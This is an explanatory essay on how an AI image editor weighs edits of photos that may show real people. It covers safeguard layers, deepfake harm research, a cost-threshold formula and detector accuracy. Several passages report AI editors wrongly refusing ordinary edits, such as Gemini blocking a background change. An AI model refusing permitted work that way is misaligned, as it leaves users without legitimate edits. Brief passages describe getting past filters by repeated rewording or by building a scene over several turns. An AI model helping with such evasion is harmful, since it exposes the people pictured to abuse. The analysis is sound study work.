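# How an image-editing model should act when it cannot tell whether a picture shows a real, identifiable person

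## What an image editor knows when a picture of a person arrives

An AI image editor takes a picture and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "make the sky darker" or "remove the man on the left", and returns a changed picture. The user needs no retouching skills. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, but the figure does not separate edits from pictures made from scratch.

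When a picture shows a person, the edit may affect someone other than the user. The editor usually cannot tell who the person is, or whether they exist, because generative models (programs that learn from many pictures to produce new ones) can now make faces that look like photographs. The editor can therefore make two kinds of mistake. It makes a wrongful edit when it carries out an edit that harms a real person who did not agree to it. It makes a wrongful refusal when it refuses an edit it should have made, such as tidying the wall behind a user in the user's own portrait.

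"Image editor" here means the whole deployed system: the model that draws, the chat model that talks with the user, and the filters and monitors around them. Some part other than the drawing model usually decides whether to allow an edit.

### How an edit works

A conventional retouching program changes pixels, the coloured points that make up a picture, where the user tells it to. A generative editor typically draws a new picture, with the old one and the instruction as guides. OpenAI's DALL·E models did this by diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step until a picture remains. The image generator that the company added to GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025): it builds the picture piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out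 a model's risks and safeguards.)

According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, an edit may change the picture "either partially or entirely". The options for narrowing the edit in OpenAI's developer reference include a mask, a second image whose transparent areas show where to edit, and a markup layer placed over the picture to guide the change. Some older models also have a setting for how closely the output should match the original, "especially facial features".

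Much of what users want from an image editor is to preserve likeness. Someone who changes the background behind their own face expects the face to stay theirs. ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, keeps more of the original detail through such edits than its predecessor did, but the same improvement makes false pictures of other people more convincing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) identifies this as the release's new safety challenge, because without safeguards the added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people, places or events).

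### Four pictures and three edits

Suppose an image editor receives four pictures, each showing one adult in office clothes from the waist up. The first is the user's selfie. The second shows a colleague who doesn't know about the request. The third shows a politician, who is a public figure, meaning someone widely known through office, work or events. Many policies apply different rules to public figures. The fourth shows a synthetic face, made with a generative model and not intended to depict any real person. All four are photorealistic, meaning they look like photographs whether or not a camera made them.

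For each picture the user asks for three edits: change the background, put the person in a swimsuit, and place the person at a crime scene. If the editor had the full truth about every face, reasonable answers would look like this:

| | Change the background | Put the person in a swimsuit | Place the person at a crime scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's selfie | Edit | Edit | Edit, in most cases |
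| A colleague | Edit | Refuse without the colleague's agreement | Refuse without the colleague's agreement |
| A politician | Edit | Refuse | Refuse a realistic version; satire is arguable |
| A synthetic face | Edit | Edit | Edit, in most cases |

Not knowing whose face is in a picture matters only when the answer to a request depends on who the person is. In the table, the answer for a background change is the same for everyone, so the editor can go ahead without knowing who it is. For a swimsuit edit, the answer depends on the person. A user may want to see how a swimsuit would look on them, and a shop may want a catalogue model who does not exist, but the colleague would have every reason to feel humiliated by the same picture.

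The model has to consider both the face and the requested edit. If it considered only the face, it would have to treat the three requests involving the colleague alike, and would either refuse a harmless new background or produce the swimsuit picture. It would also get either the colleague's case or the catalogue model's wrong if it considered only the edit, because it would treat them alike.

Some of the cells are open to dispute. A selfie at a crime scene could be a joke or a costume test for a film, but it could also serve as false evidence and harm people outside the picture. A picture of a synthetic suspect could go on the cover of a thriller or illustrate an invented news story. Pictures of politicians are difficult to judge because they may be satire. OpenAI's DALL·E models had safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. In 2025 OpenAI dropped that general block for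 adult public figures, citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It instead applied the safeguards it already used for edits of uploaded photorealistic images of people, and let public figures opt out.

The people in the example are adults because pictures of children need different rules. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it allowed no edits to uploaded pictures of photorealistic children.

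The first and third edits can be the same operation for the model that generates the image. Both keep the person and replace the surroundings, and a user could mark the same area for each. But the finished pictures would lead viewers to believe different things about the person. An editor therefore has to judge a request by what a viewer would come to believe, rather than assume that background changes are safe and changes to the body are not.

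### What reaches the system

The most obvious evidence is the pixels. A program can use them for face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person, or for face recognition, which compares the face with stored faces to find out whose it is. A model may receive fewer pixels than the user sent. According to OpenAI's guide to its vision models (models that analyse pictures), the system may resize images first. At one common setting for GPT-6 Astra, a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels shrinks to 1,600 by 1,600. At the lowest setting it has to fit within 512 by 512, which leaves about a sixteenth of the original pixels. A face is still easy to see at that size, but faint traces of how someone made the picture may be lost.

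Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the pixels, such as the date, camera model or place. Some of it is provenance data, which records the picture's origin and edits. The most developed kind is the C2PA manifest, a cryptographically signed record in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Metadata may reach the company's servers without reaching the model, since OpenAI states in the same guide that the model does not process original file names or metadata. If the synthetic face arrives with a manifest that marks it as synthetic, another part of the editor has to read the manifest and pass the information on.

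A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in a picture's pixels. It is meant to be invisible, so reading it takes a matching detector. OpenAI adds both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to the pictures that Images 2.5 produces. Whether an editor also checks incoming pictures for such marks is a separate design decision.

The instruction mostly describes the edit and contains little information about the face. It may include a name, or a claim such as "this is me", but anyone can type that claim, and the wording is the same whether it is true or false.

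Earlier messages can show why a user wants a colleague's portrait on a plain background, such as for a staff page they have been planning. They can also give the model reason to be careful, for instance if the user has been complaining about the colleague. OpenAI's tools let users refine a picture over many turns, so a user could build a crime scene by asking for a dark street, then police tape, then a knife on the ground, without ever asking for a crime scene. Checks that consider each request separately could miss this. Developers can also send a single picture and prompt straight to the image model, in which case there is no earlier conversation to consult.

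Finally, the account may include the user's age, a payment record and a history of earlier requests. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which OpenAI says can help it detect abuse. Some developers must also verify their organisation before they can use the image models. An account is evidence about the person asking, but even a verified name does not show that the face in the selfie belongs to the account holder unless the system compares that face with a trusted picture of them.

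### Where the editor can stop a request

An image editor can refuse a request at several points. OpenAI's published description of these points in Images 2.5, the release before the current Images 2.6, shows what each one adds.

In ChatGPT, the user talks with a chat model, which calls the image generator as a tool. OpenAI described the chat model in 2025 as the first line of defence because it can decline to make that call. It can also ask whose picture this is or suggest a milder edit, whereas a later filter can only allow or block. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses language models at this stage to check requests against its policies, and refuses those that break the rules before they reach the image model.

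OpenAI next checks the inputs with a monitor, a second model that handles both text and pictures and is trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the company's content policies. The monitor examines everything that goes into the generator and blocks the request if any part violates policy. In the colleague's case, though, each part looks innocent on its own. The portrait is an ordinary office photograph, and the words "put the person in a swimsuit" could come from any clothing shop.

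The harm comes from the combination of picture and instruction, so the two should be checked together. In the 2.5 card, OpenAI lists a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to catch malicious edits. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, does not list such a step, although the monitor there also received both text and images. A joint check can establish that the swimsuit is for a photorealistic adult in office clothes and not for a cartoon or a shop dummy, but it cannot establish whether that adult is the user or the colleague.

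The monitor then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The picture provides evidence that was unavailable to earlier checks, because an instruction like "make it more dramatic" reveals little about the result and the generator may add things nobody requested. The early and late checks do not fully overlap. In OpenAI's April test, which used prompts written to provoke violations, the prompt check caught 60 of 685 violating pictures that the image check had missed.

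Enforcement can continue after the model returns an image. In its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI also reviews conversations later and suspends some accounts that show a pattern. Such a review can draw on many requests, but it is too late to protect the colleague whose picture has already been returned.

More checks give the editor more chances to catch a dangerous edit, but they help much less in identifying the person, because they all use the same pixels, file, words and account. An output check that has only the finished picture must treat a swimsuit picture of the user and one of the colleague alike, because it cannot tell which person is the user.

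### Five questions about one face

People often ask whether a picture is "real", which can mean at least five different things. Is it photorealistic? Was it taken with a camera? Does it depict a real person? Can anyone identify that person? Did that person agree to this edit?

Five questions about a picture need separate answers, because the answer to one doesn't settle the next: whether it is photorealistic, whether a camera took it, whether it depicts a real person, whether anyone else could identify that person from it, and whether that person agreed to the edit. Suppose a woman who writes an anonymous blog about her illness uses a generative model to turn her own snapshots into a photorealistic picture of her from behind, with different hair and clothes. She then uploads it to an image editor and asks for a garden in place of the bedroom. The picture depicts a real person, and she agreed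 to the edit, since she is the one requesting it. But no camera took the picture, and nobody else could identify her from it, not even her sister.

Tools tend to address only one of these questions. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, to give uploaded pictures one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. These labels describe only appearance and estimated age. If the classifier works as intended, the selfie, the colleague, the politician and the synthetic face all get the label "photorealistic adult".

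How a picture was made is a poor guide to who is in it. A photograph may show a wax figure, and an AI-generated picture may show a living politician. GPT-4o could often produce such a likeness from a text prompt alone. An editing model that assumed AI-generated pictures can't harm anyone would agree to place the politician's generated likeness at a crime scene.

Identification depends on who is looking. An identifiable person is a real person whom someone could recognise from the picture, alone or with other available information (data-protection law has its own, more exact tests). Millions of people would recognise the politician, while perhaps forty would recognise the colleague, but those forty are the people whose opinions matter most to the colleague at work. A name badge or a tattoo can be enough to identify someone whose face is hidden. A person can be identifiable even if the editor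 recognises no one, so switching off face recognition does not make the colleague any less identifiable.

A person's agreement covers only the edits they agreed to. The colleague may have posed willingly and may have approved the portrait, with a new background, for the staff page, but that covers only the first of the three requests. With the selfie, the request itself is the agreement if the face is the user's, though the editor usually has only the user's word for that.

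## Weighing a wrongful edit against a wrongful refusal

An image-editing model that has only the user's word about whose face is in a picture will sometimes decide wrongly. Better evidence can reduce both wrongful edits and wrongful refusals, but without it, the model can reduce one only by increasing the other. How readily it should refuse depends on how much harm each mistake does and to whom.

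### Who bears a wrongful edit

A wrongful edit mostly harms the person in the picture, and researchers have studied this harm most closely for sexualised pictures. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Of these, 8.0% said that since they turned 18 someone had digitally altered an image, without their permission, to show them nude or in a sexual way. The survey also covered secret filming, stolen images, threats and unwanted sharing. Among people who reported any of the five kinds of abuse, 61.4% named at least one harm and 33.4% said their mental health had suffered. These figures pool all five kinds, so they are only a rough guide to the harm a fabricated picture does.

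In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) studied only fabricated pictures, interviewing 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. The victims described anxiety, shame and withdrawal from social life, much as victims of leaked genuine pictures do. They also had to persuade other people that the pictures were fake. One woman learned that a manager had followed a fake subscription page in her name, believing it was her side job. Another feared that an employer might find the picture in 20 years. So few interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they show that one edit can keep harming someone for years.

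The harm also varies widely from person to person. Some of Umbach and colleagues' respondents felt no impact, often because nobody else had seen the picture, though the questionnaire had no option for saying so. For some of the Australian interviewees, the possibility alone that a picture might circulate caused lasting anxiety. Any single figure for the harm of a wrongful edit is therefore an average over people it would barely affect and people whose lives it would badly upset, and the model can't tell in advance which of them is in the picture.

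Children face the same abuse. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate was modelled from surveys of about 1,000 children in each country.

A false scene, such as the politician at the crime scene, does harm by changing what viewers believe, and a label may not prevent that. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Some participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, or of a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. After an explicit warning that the particular video was a deepfake, between 47% and 56% still judged the person guilty because of what it showed. When background noise drowned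 out the official's confession, 10% to 12% did. The experiments used video rather than still images, and the people were invented, so some participants may have been judging a character in a story. Still, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fake videos lowered support for politicians and that fact-checks did not fully restore it.

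Sometimes an edit harms people who appear in neither the original picture nor the edited one. After a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" the agent in a still from a video. Grok produced an invented face. MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture spread with a false name, and that people turned their anger on at least two uninvolved men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. It isn't clear where the name came from, so the picture was probably only part of the cause.

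### Who bears a wrongful refusal

Wrongful refusals mostly harm the user, and the harm is typically small. On Google's developer forum, a customer complained in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* that Gemini had blocked a background change to a personal photograph without giving a reason. The same customer later wrote that the problem had gone within 48 hours. Another user was intermittently refused when restoring old family snapshots. Someone designing a character reported in *The safety checks are a bit too strict* that the work had stopped with a generic error, so it is unclear whether a safety rule was the cause. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread about blocked fashion pictures, a user objected that blanket restrictions penalize a large group of ordinary users for rare abuse.

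Another user on the forum made the opposite complaint. *Urgent Concern Regarding NSFW Image Generation and User Safety in Gemini* warned that Gemini would put a real person from an uploaded photograph into a two-piece swimsuit. Posts like these illustrate what people lose, but they can't show how often it happens. Measuring that requires a test with known right answers.

Other refusals do more than frustrate the user. If the model won't put a minister into an absurd scene, a satirist can't make the joke and the public loses some criticism of a person in power. Someone who wants to blur strangers' faces before posting a street photograph is trying to protect them. If the model refuses because the picture contains real people, the strangers stay recognisable and the refusal harms the people it was supposed to protect. Mistakenly allowing the blur usually does little damage, because blurring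 makes a person harder to identify.

Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, made the general argument against blanket refusals in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written the week the company launched GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Jang argued that broad restrictions feel safest to the people who write them, so everyday pleasures such as a good meme have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. People also tend to overlook what is lost through inaction, because nobody sees the pictures that were never made. In one of Jang's examples, earlier models refused requests to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian.

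Jang's argument gives a good reason to count wrongful refusals, but it contains no figures for either mistake, and OpenAI benefits when people make more pictures. The policy also shifted some of the work to the people depicted, through an opt-out list that Jang presented as a way for anyone the models could depict to decide for themselves. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The list also offers little to the colleague, whose portrait is uploaded. Some people would give up every edit of their photographs in return for protection. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for owners who want commercial editors to refuse any change to a picture.

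A company that sets its rules by the complaints it receives will probably underrate wrongful edits. A refused user knows at once and can complain, but the colleague may never learn that the swimsuit picture exists. People who do find out often keep quiet. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had neither told anyone nor reported the abuse. In *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, by the US child-safety non-profit Thorn, 62% of young people who were not victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of victims had.

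### The threshold

If we assign a number to the harm from each mistake, we can calculate when the model should refuse. Let p be the probability that the edit would be wrongful, given all the information available to the model about the request. Let C_edit be the harm from a wrongful edit and C_refusal the harm from a wrongful refusal, and suppose that correct decisions cause no harm.

Allowing the edit is a mistake only if the edit is wrongful, so its expected cost, meaning its average over many requests like this one, is p × C_edit. Refusing is a mistake only if the edit would have been fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_refusal. The editor should stop allowing when allowing becomes the more expensive choice:

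p × C_edit > (1 − p) × C_refusal

Solving for p gives

p > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_edit)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Charles Elkan derived the general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a paper about programs that classify cases when some errors are worse than others.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so we can set the loss from a wrongful refusal to 1. The other losses in the table are illustrative values that show how the formula behaves.

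| Edit | Cost of a wrongful edit | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the background | 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 | 80% |
| Place the person in a false scene | 99 | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Sexualise the person | 999 | 1 / 1,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose p is 5% for all three requests. The editor should then change the background and refuse the other two, even though the uncertainty about the face is the same each time. Refusing the background change would be justified only if the probability that the edit was wrongful were above 80%, because a colleague who is given a grey backdrop they didn't ask for loses very little.

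A low threshold can seem paranoid to users. At 1%, the editor refuses to create a false scene even when an estimated 98 out of 100 such requests are harmless. Those 98 users did nothing wrong, but the editor refuses them because the threshold is based on the assumption that each harmful edit is 99 times as bad as one wrongful refusal.

### Asking as a third choice

An editing model that talks with its users can also ask a question before it decides, such as whether the person in the picture has agreed. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) studies a similar choice and shows that a machine that reads characters should decline to classify one whenever its most probable reading isn't probable enough. This "reject option" is worth having because setting a doubtful case aside does less harm than getting it wrong.

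Suppose, again for illustration, that asking has a loss of 0.2 because it delays every user, a wrongful edit has a loss of 20, and a wrongful refusal still has a loss of 1. Suppose also that the editor always decides correctly once it has the answer. Asking then has a loss of 0.2 whatever p is. Allowing the edit has an expected loss of 20p, which is less than 0.2 when p is below 1%. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.2 when p is above 80%. So the editor should allow the edit when p is below 1%, refuse when p is above 80%, and ask in between.

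| Probability that the edit is wrongful | Cost of allowing | Cost of asking | Cost of refusing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.995 | Allow |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 90% | 18.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Refuse |

If the editor could not ask, it would switch from allowing to refusing at 1/21 (about 4.8%). Asking is most useful near that point, where allowing and refusing are about equally bad.

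The middle band is this wide only if the user's answer settles the matter, but a user can lie about consent. Suppose instead that asking exposes half of the wrongful requests and the editor carries out the rest. The expected loss from asking is then 0.2 + 10p, which is lower than that of the other choices only when p is between 2% and about 7.3%. If asking exposes fewer than about 21% of wrongful requests, it is never the choice with the lowest expected loss.

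The value of asking also depends on the edit. For the background change, even a perfect answer is not worth the delay. At a probability of 80%, all three choices have an expected loss of 0.2, and at any other probability either allowing or refusing has a lower expected loss than asking. For the sexualised edit, weighted at 999, asking would be the best choice from 0.02% to 80% if the answer were perfect, but only from 0.04% to 0.16% if the question exposed half of the wrongful requests. Asking "do they agree?" therefore helps least with the edits where a true answer would be worth most, unless the editor can check it.

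### Objections to the calculation

The formula adds up harms as though one person bore them all. A patient who accepts a risky operation stands to gain from it, but the colleague gains nothing from the swimsuit picture and wasn't asked. She also can't decline the edit, whereas a user who is refused can try another editor. These are reasons to give her harm extra weight, though they don't determine how much.

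A company that caps wrongful edits to avoid weighing the pictured woman's humiliation against wrongful refusals is still weighing them. Suppose it allows one wrongful edit in every 10,000 swimsuit requests and refuses as few people as that cap permits. If preventing one more wrongful edit would take 500 more wrongful refusals, and the company leaves the cap where it is, it has decided that preventing the edit isn't worth 500 refusals. If the company states this trade-off openly, other people can at least argue with it.

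A refusal prevents harm only if some refused users don't go on to find a less careful tool, and interviews with perpetrators suggest that even a modest obstacle would stop some people. Some of the ten whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed described what they had done as impulsive, or as playing around with an app, and one had been surprised at how easy it was. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised pictures on X, likewise suggests that falling cost and technical barriers may make the problem worse. Ten people's recollections are thin evidence, though, for how many people a refusal would stop.

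The threshold applies to one request at a time, but a determined user can make many. If a filter misses a certain abusive request 5% of the time and each rewording is an independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch the next. Even so, the editor should consider earlier attempts when judging a new one. A tenth rewording of a refused swimsuit edit is a reason to raise p, although people with innocent requests also try again when a tool fails.

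Estimates of how many people have experienced sexual deepfake abuse vary widely. Flynn and colleagues cite studies in which between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults reported it. In the United States, 4% of teenagers in Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) said someone had made deepfake nudes of them, compared with 6% in a Thorn survey from 2024. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 36.3% of 557 US teenagers reported a sexual AI image made without their consent. Steel drew the sample from a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, so the participating families may be unusual. A further difficulty, described in the review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, is that many studies count deepfakes together with other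 abuse of intimate images.

None of these surveys measures p. They count people who have suffered the abuse, while p concerns requests, and one user may make hundreds of pictures of the same person. The relative harms of a wrongful edit and a wrongful refusal are even less certain, because nobody has measured how many refused edits would be as bad as one person's humiliation.

The decision often stays the same even when the numbers are far off. For a given p, the editor should refuse if a wrongful edit is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At 5% that ratio is 19. A sexualised picture of the colleague seems safely more than 19 times as bad as a refused swimsuit edit, given what the Australian victims described, so the editor should refuse whether the true figure is 200 or 2,000. The decision to allow the background change is just as secure, because at 5% a wrongful one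 would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a refusal to justify refusing. For satire, the answer can easily depend on exactly how bad each mistake is.

### The case for fixed prohibitions

Some people would prohibit certain edits, however unlikely they are to be wrongful. The moral argument is that many small benefits can't add up to justify a grave harm to one person. Suppose a model receives a million swimsuit requests, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrongful. Allowing them all would produce about 1,000 wrongful edits. If each wrongful edit does 999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the illustrative ratio used here, those edits would do as much harm as refusing the other 999,000 requests, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either policy.

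Many people would find that absurd. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a parallel in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A worker lies injured in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon holds that he should be rescued at once because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to his pain. Scanlon thinks the number of viewers makes no difference.

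However, people routinely accept small risks of grave harm for convenience. Delivery vans kill some pedestrians, and hardly anyone wants to ban home delivery. This comparison works better for careless mistakes than for abuse. Pedestrians also benefit from home delivery, and the van driver doesn't mean to hit anyone. But the colleague gets nothing from a lenient swimsuit policy, and the person who asks for the edited picture of her may well intend to humiliate her.

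There are also practical arguments for prohibitions. A user can lower an estimated probability by telling a good story, but a prohibition applies whatever the user says. The company that weighs the two errors also earns money from the edits it allows. And a threshold of 0.1% is hard to apply honestly, because such a small probability is hard to establish. Even if a company checked 3,000 random requests of some kind and found no wrongful edits, it could be only just 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. For each request it checked, it would have to find out who was in the picture and what they had agreed to.

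The main reply is that a prohibition doesn't get rid of uncertainty. A rule against sexualised edits of real people applies only if the edit is sexualised and the person is real, and both will be uncertain. It may be unclear whether a swimsuit in a shop catalogue is sexual, or whether the catalogue model is a synthetic face. Somebody still has to decide how likely both conditions must be before the rule applies, which means setting a threshold and weighing the harms of wrongful edits and refusals. If the rule were instead to refuse whenever there was any chance of harming someone, the editor would have to refuse requests for new backgrounds as well. Prohibitions also harm some people, such as the user who wants to see a swimsuit on their own body before buying it.

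The prohibition is still clearly right for images of children. UNICEF treats sexualised AI images of children as child sexual abuse material even when no identifiable child appears in them, arguing that they normalise exploitation and fuel demand. If so, it doesn't matter whether the face is real, and the editor has no legitimate request to weigh against refusal. Jang, who argued for weighing trade-offs in almost every other case, also reported choosing stricter protections whenever a decision involved people under 18.

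For sexualised edits of adults, the two approaches mostly lead to the same answer. An editor that refuses whenever the chance that a picture shows a real person is above 0.1% will refuse nearly every photorealistic picture of an adult it knows nothing about, because it can seldom establish that the chance is so low. A company can therefore weigh the harms once, when it writes the rule, rather than each time a user offers a reason. As a result, some people will be refused swimsuit edits of their own selfies. The choice of approach matters most for false scenes involving public figures, where a fixed ban would stop some damaging lies but also a good deal of legitimate ridicule.

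## Judging from the picture whether the face is real

An image-editing model that refuses sexualised edits unless it is almost sure that nobody real is in the picture can start by examining the picture itself. A program can usually detect from the pixels whether a photorealistic person is present. It is much harder to determine whether the face is synthetic, and even a correct answer doesn't establish whether the picture shows a real person.

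### Finding a photorealistic person

In March 2025 OpenAI published test results for the three-label classifier it ran on uploads to GPT-4o's image generator. The test used close to 4,000 images, about half showing photorealistic people and the rest showing adults and children in other styles. For children, recall is the share of the children that the classifier found, and precision is the share of its "child" labels that were correct.

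| Label | Images in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier missed only about 20 of 2,033 people. It was worse at telling adults from children, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to label borderline cases as children. OpenAI warned that it might misjudge younger-looking adults. In the published figures, about 206 of the 919 adults did not get the adult label. At most about 20 of them were missed altogether, so the classifier must have labelled roughly 185 or more as children, about a fifth of all the adults in the test. Because of the launch ban on editing pictures of photorealistic children, an adult labelled as a child couldn't change even the background of a selfie.

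More than a quarter of the test images showed a photorealistic child. Ordinary uploads will have a different base rate (how common something is among all requests, before any evidence about a particular one), which changes how often a "child" label is correct. The classifier's recall was 97%, so it caught about 1,080 of the 1,113 images of children. Its precision was 80%, so it also gave the "child" label to about 270 other images. Those were a little over 9% of the nearly 2,900 test images that did not show a photorealistic child.

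Suppose that 5% of 10,000 uploads show children. The classifier correctly labels 485 of those 500 pictures "child", but it also gives that label to a little over 9% of the other 9,500, or about 890. Only about 35% of the roughly 1,375 pictures labelled "child" show a child.

This calculation assumes that both error rates would be the same for real uploads as in the test, and they may not be. Most of the wrongly flagged images showed photorealistic adults, who made up less than a third of the non-child images in the test. If the other 9,500 uploads were all photographs of adults, the classifier would flag about 1,900 of them, and precision would fall to about 20%. But if OpenAI had filled the test with unusually hard cases, the real error rates would be lower.

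OpenAI could reasonably accept a precision of 35% from the classifier, because a 35% chance that the person is a child is far more than enough to refuse a sexualised edit. But it is a much weaker reason to refuse a new background, and the launch rule treated both edits alike. It is therefore better for an editor to pass on the probability behind the label than to ban editing whenever the label is "child".

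These figures are out of date, and OpenAI has not published newer ones. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the later card for Images 2.5 gives the newer monitor's accuracy at spotting photorealistic people or children. The Images 2.0 card, published in April, reports that the safeguards together caught 96.1% of the policy-violating pictures made in the standard mode and 87.5% of those made in the slower "thinking" mode. But a picture can violate policy without showing anyone, so those rates don't measure how accurately the monitor spots people.

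A developer also cannot assume that a capable general model will do this easy job well. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to pick out pictures with photorealistic faces. The model was usually right when it reported such a face, but it missed so many that the team checked by hand every picture it had rejected.

### Whether people can spot a synthetic face

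Developers rely on people to label test pictures and hear appeals, so it matters how well people can tell real faces from generated ones. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid's 2022 experiments are the usual starting point. According to a later study, *What you see is not what you get anymore*, their 315 untrained participants classified 48.2% of faces correctly, slightly worse than chance. A separate group of 219, who had first learned about typical flaws in generated faces, reached 59%.

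Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, do somewhat better. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants one face at a time, either a photograph or a synthetic face made by StyleGAN3. StyleGAN3 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator in which one network makes faces while another tries to tell them from photographs. Super-recognisers spotted 41% of the synthetic faces, and two groups of ordinary participants spotted 30% and 31%. All the groups tended to answer "real". After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the super-recognisers did no better than chance, and the ordinary participants did worse than chance because the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the photographs.

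About five minutes of training raised detection rates to 64% in a new group of super-recognisers and to 51%, only chance level, in a new group of ordinary participants. The training covered rendering faults, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly, so it will help less as generators produce fewer of them.

Studies of newer generators have produced very different results. In the first experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 110 people tried to tell photographs from fictional faces made with ChatGPT, and were right 43% of the time. The researchers estimated a 20% chance of recognising a synthetic face. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged portraits from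 ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

Differences in method probably explain much of that gap. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of each synthetic picture until it resembled its matching photograph. Kim and Kim describe no such matching, and their more successful phone users often relied on texture or a painting-like look. Their participants also found the test through social media and played it as a game with a score at the end, which may have attracted people who were good at it. Accuracy also varied by generator, as phone users classified 88.3% of the Imagen portraits correctly but only 79.9% of those from ChatGPT.

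Other results fall between these extremes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, June 2026) reported 65.5% accuracy among 172 people aged 18 to 30, who saw each face for under three seconds. They correctly identified about 74% of the photographs and about 57% of the synthetic faces, which were made with Adobe Firefly. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult pictures, and 165 users averaged 54% accuracy. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study of 50,444 people that used a broader mix of portraits, full figures and groups. Accuracy was 76% on synthetic pictures and 74% on authentic ones.

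A reviewer's confidence is also a weak sign that their judgment is correct. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. Ivory and colleagues found that people were more confident when they were right, but only slightly. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.83 for correct answers about faces and 3.51 for wrong ones.

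### How detectors do outside the laboratory

Detectors can use traces too fine for people to notice, and many score almost perfectly on the collections of pictures their developers chose. Chandra and colleagues tested three freely available image detectors on 1,975 pictures with photorealistic faces that people had flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024, on social media or through the checking service TrueMedia.org. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine picture. Guessing gives 0.5. The detectors had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on their original test material, but scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the new pictures.

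The best commercial detector, in its December 2024 version, was more useful. It classified 82% of the pictures correctly and caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the pictures it flagged were fake. Users often submitted a picture because they couldn't judge it themselves, so these pictures are probably harder to classify than ordinary uploads.

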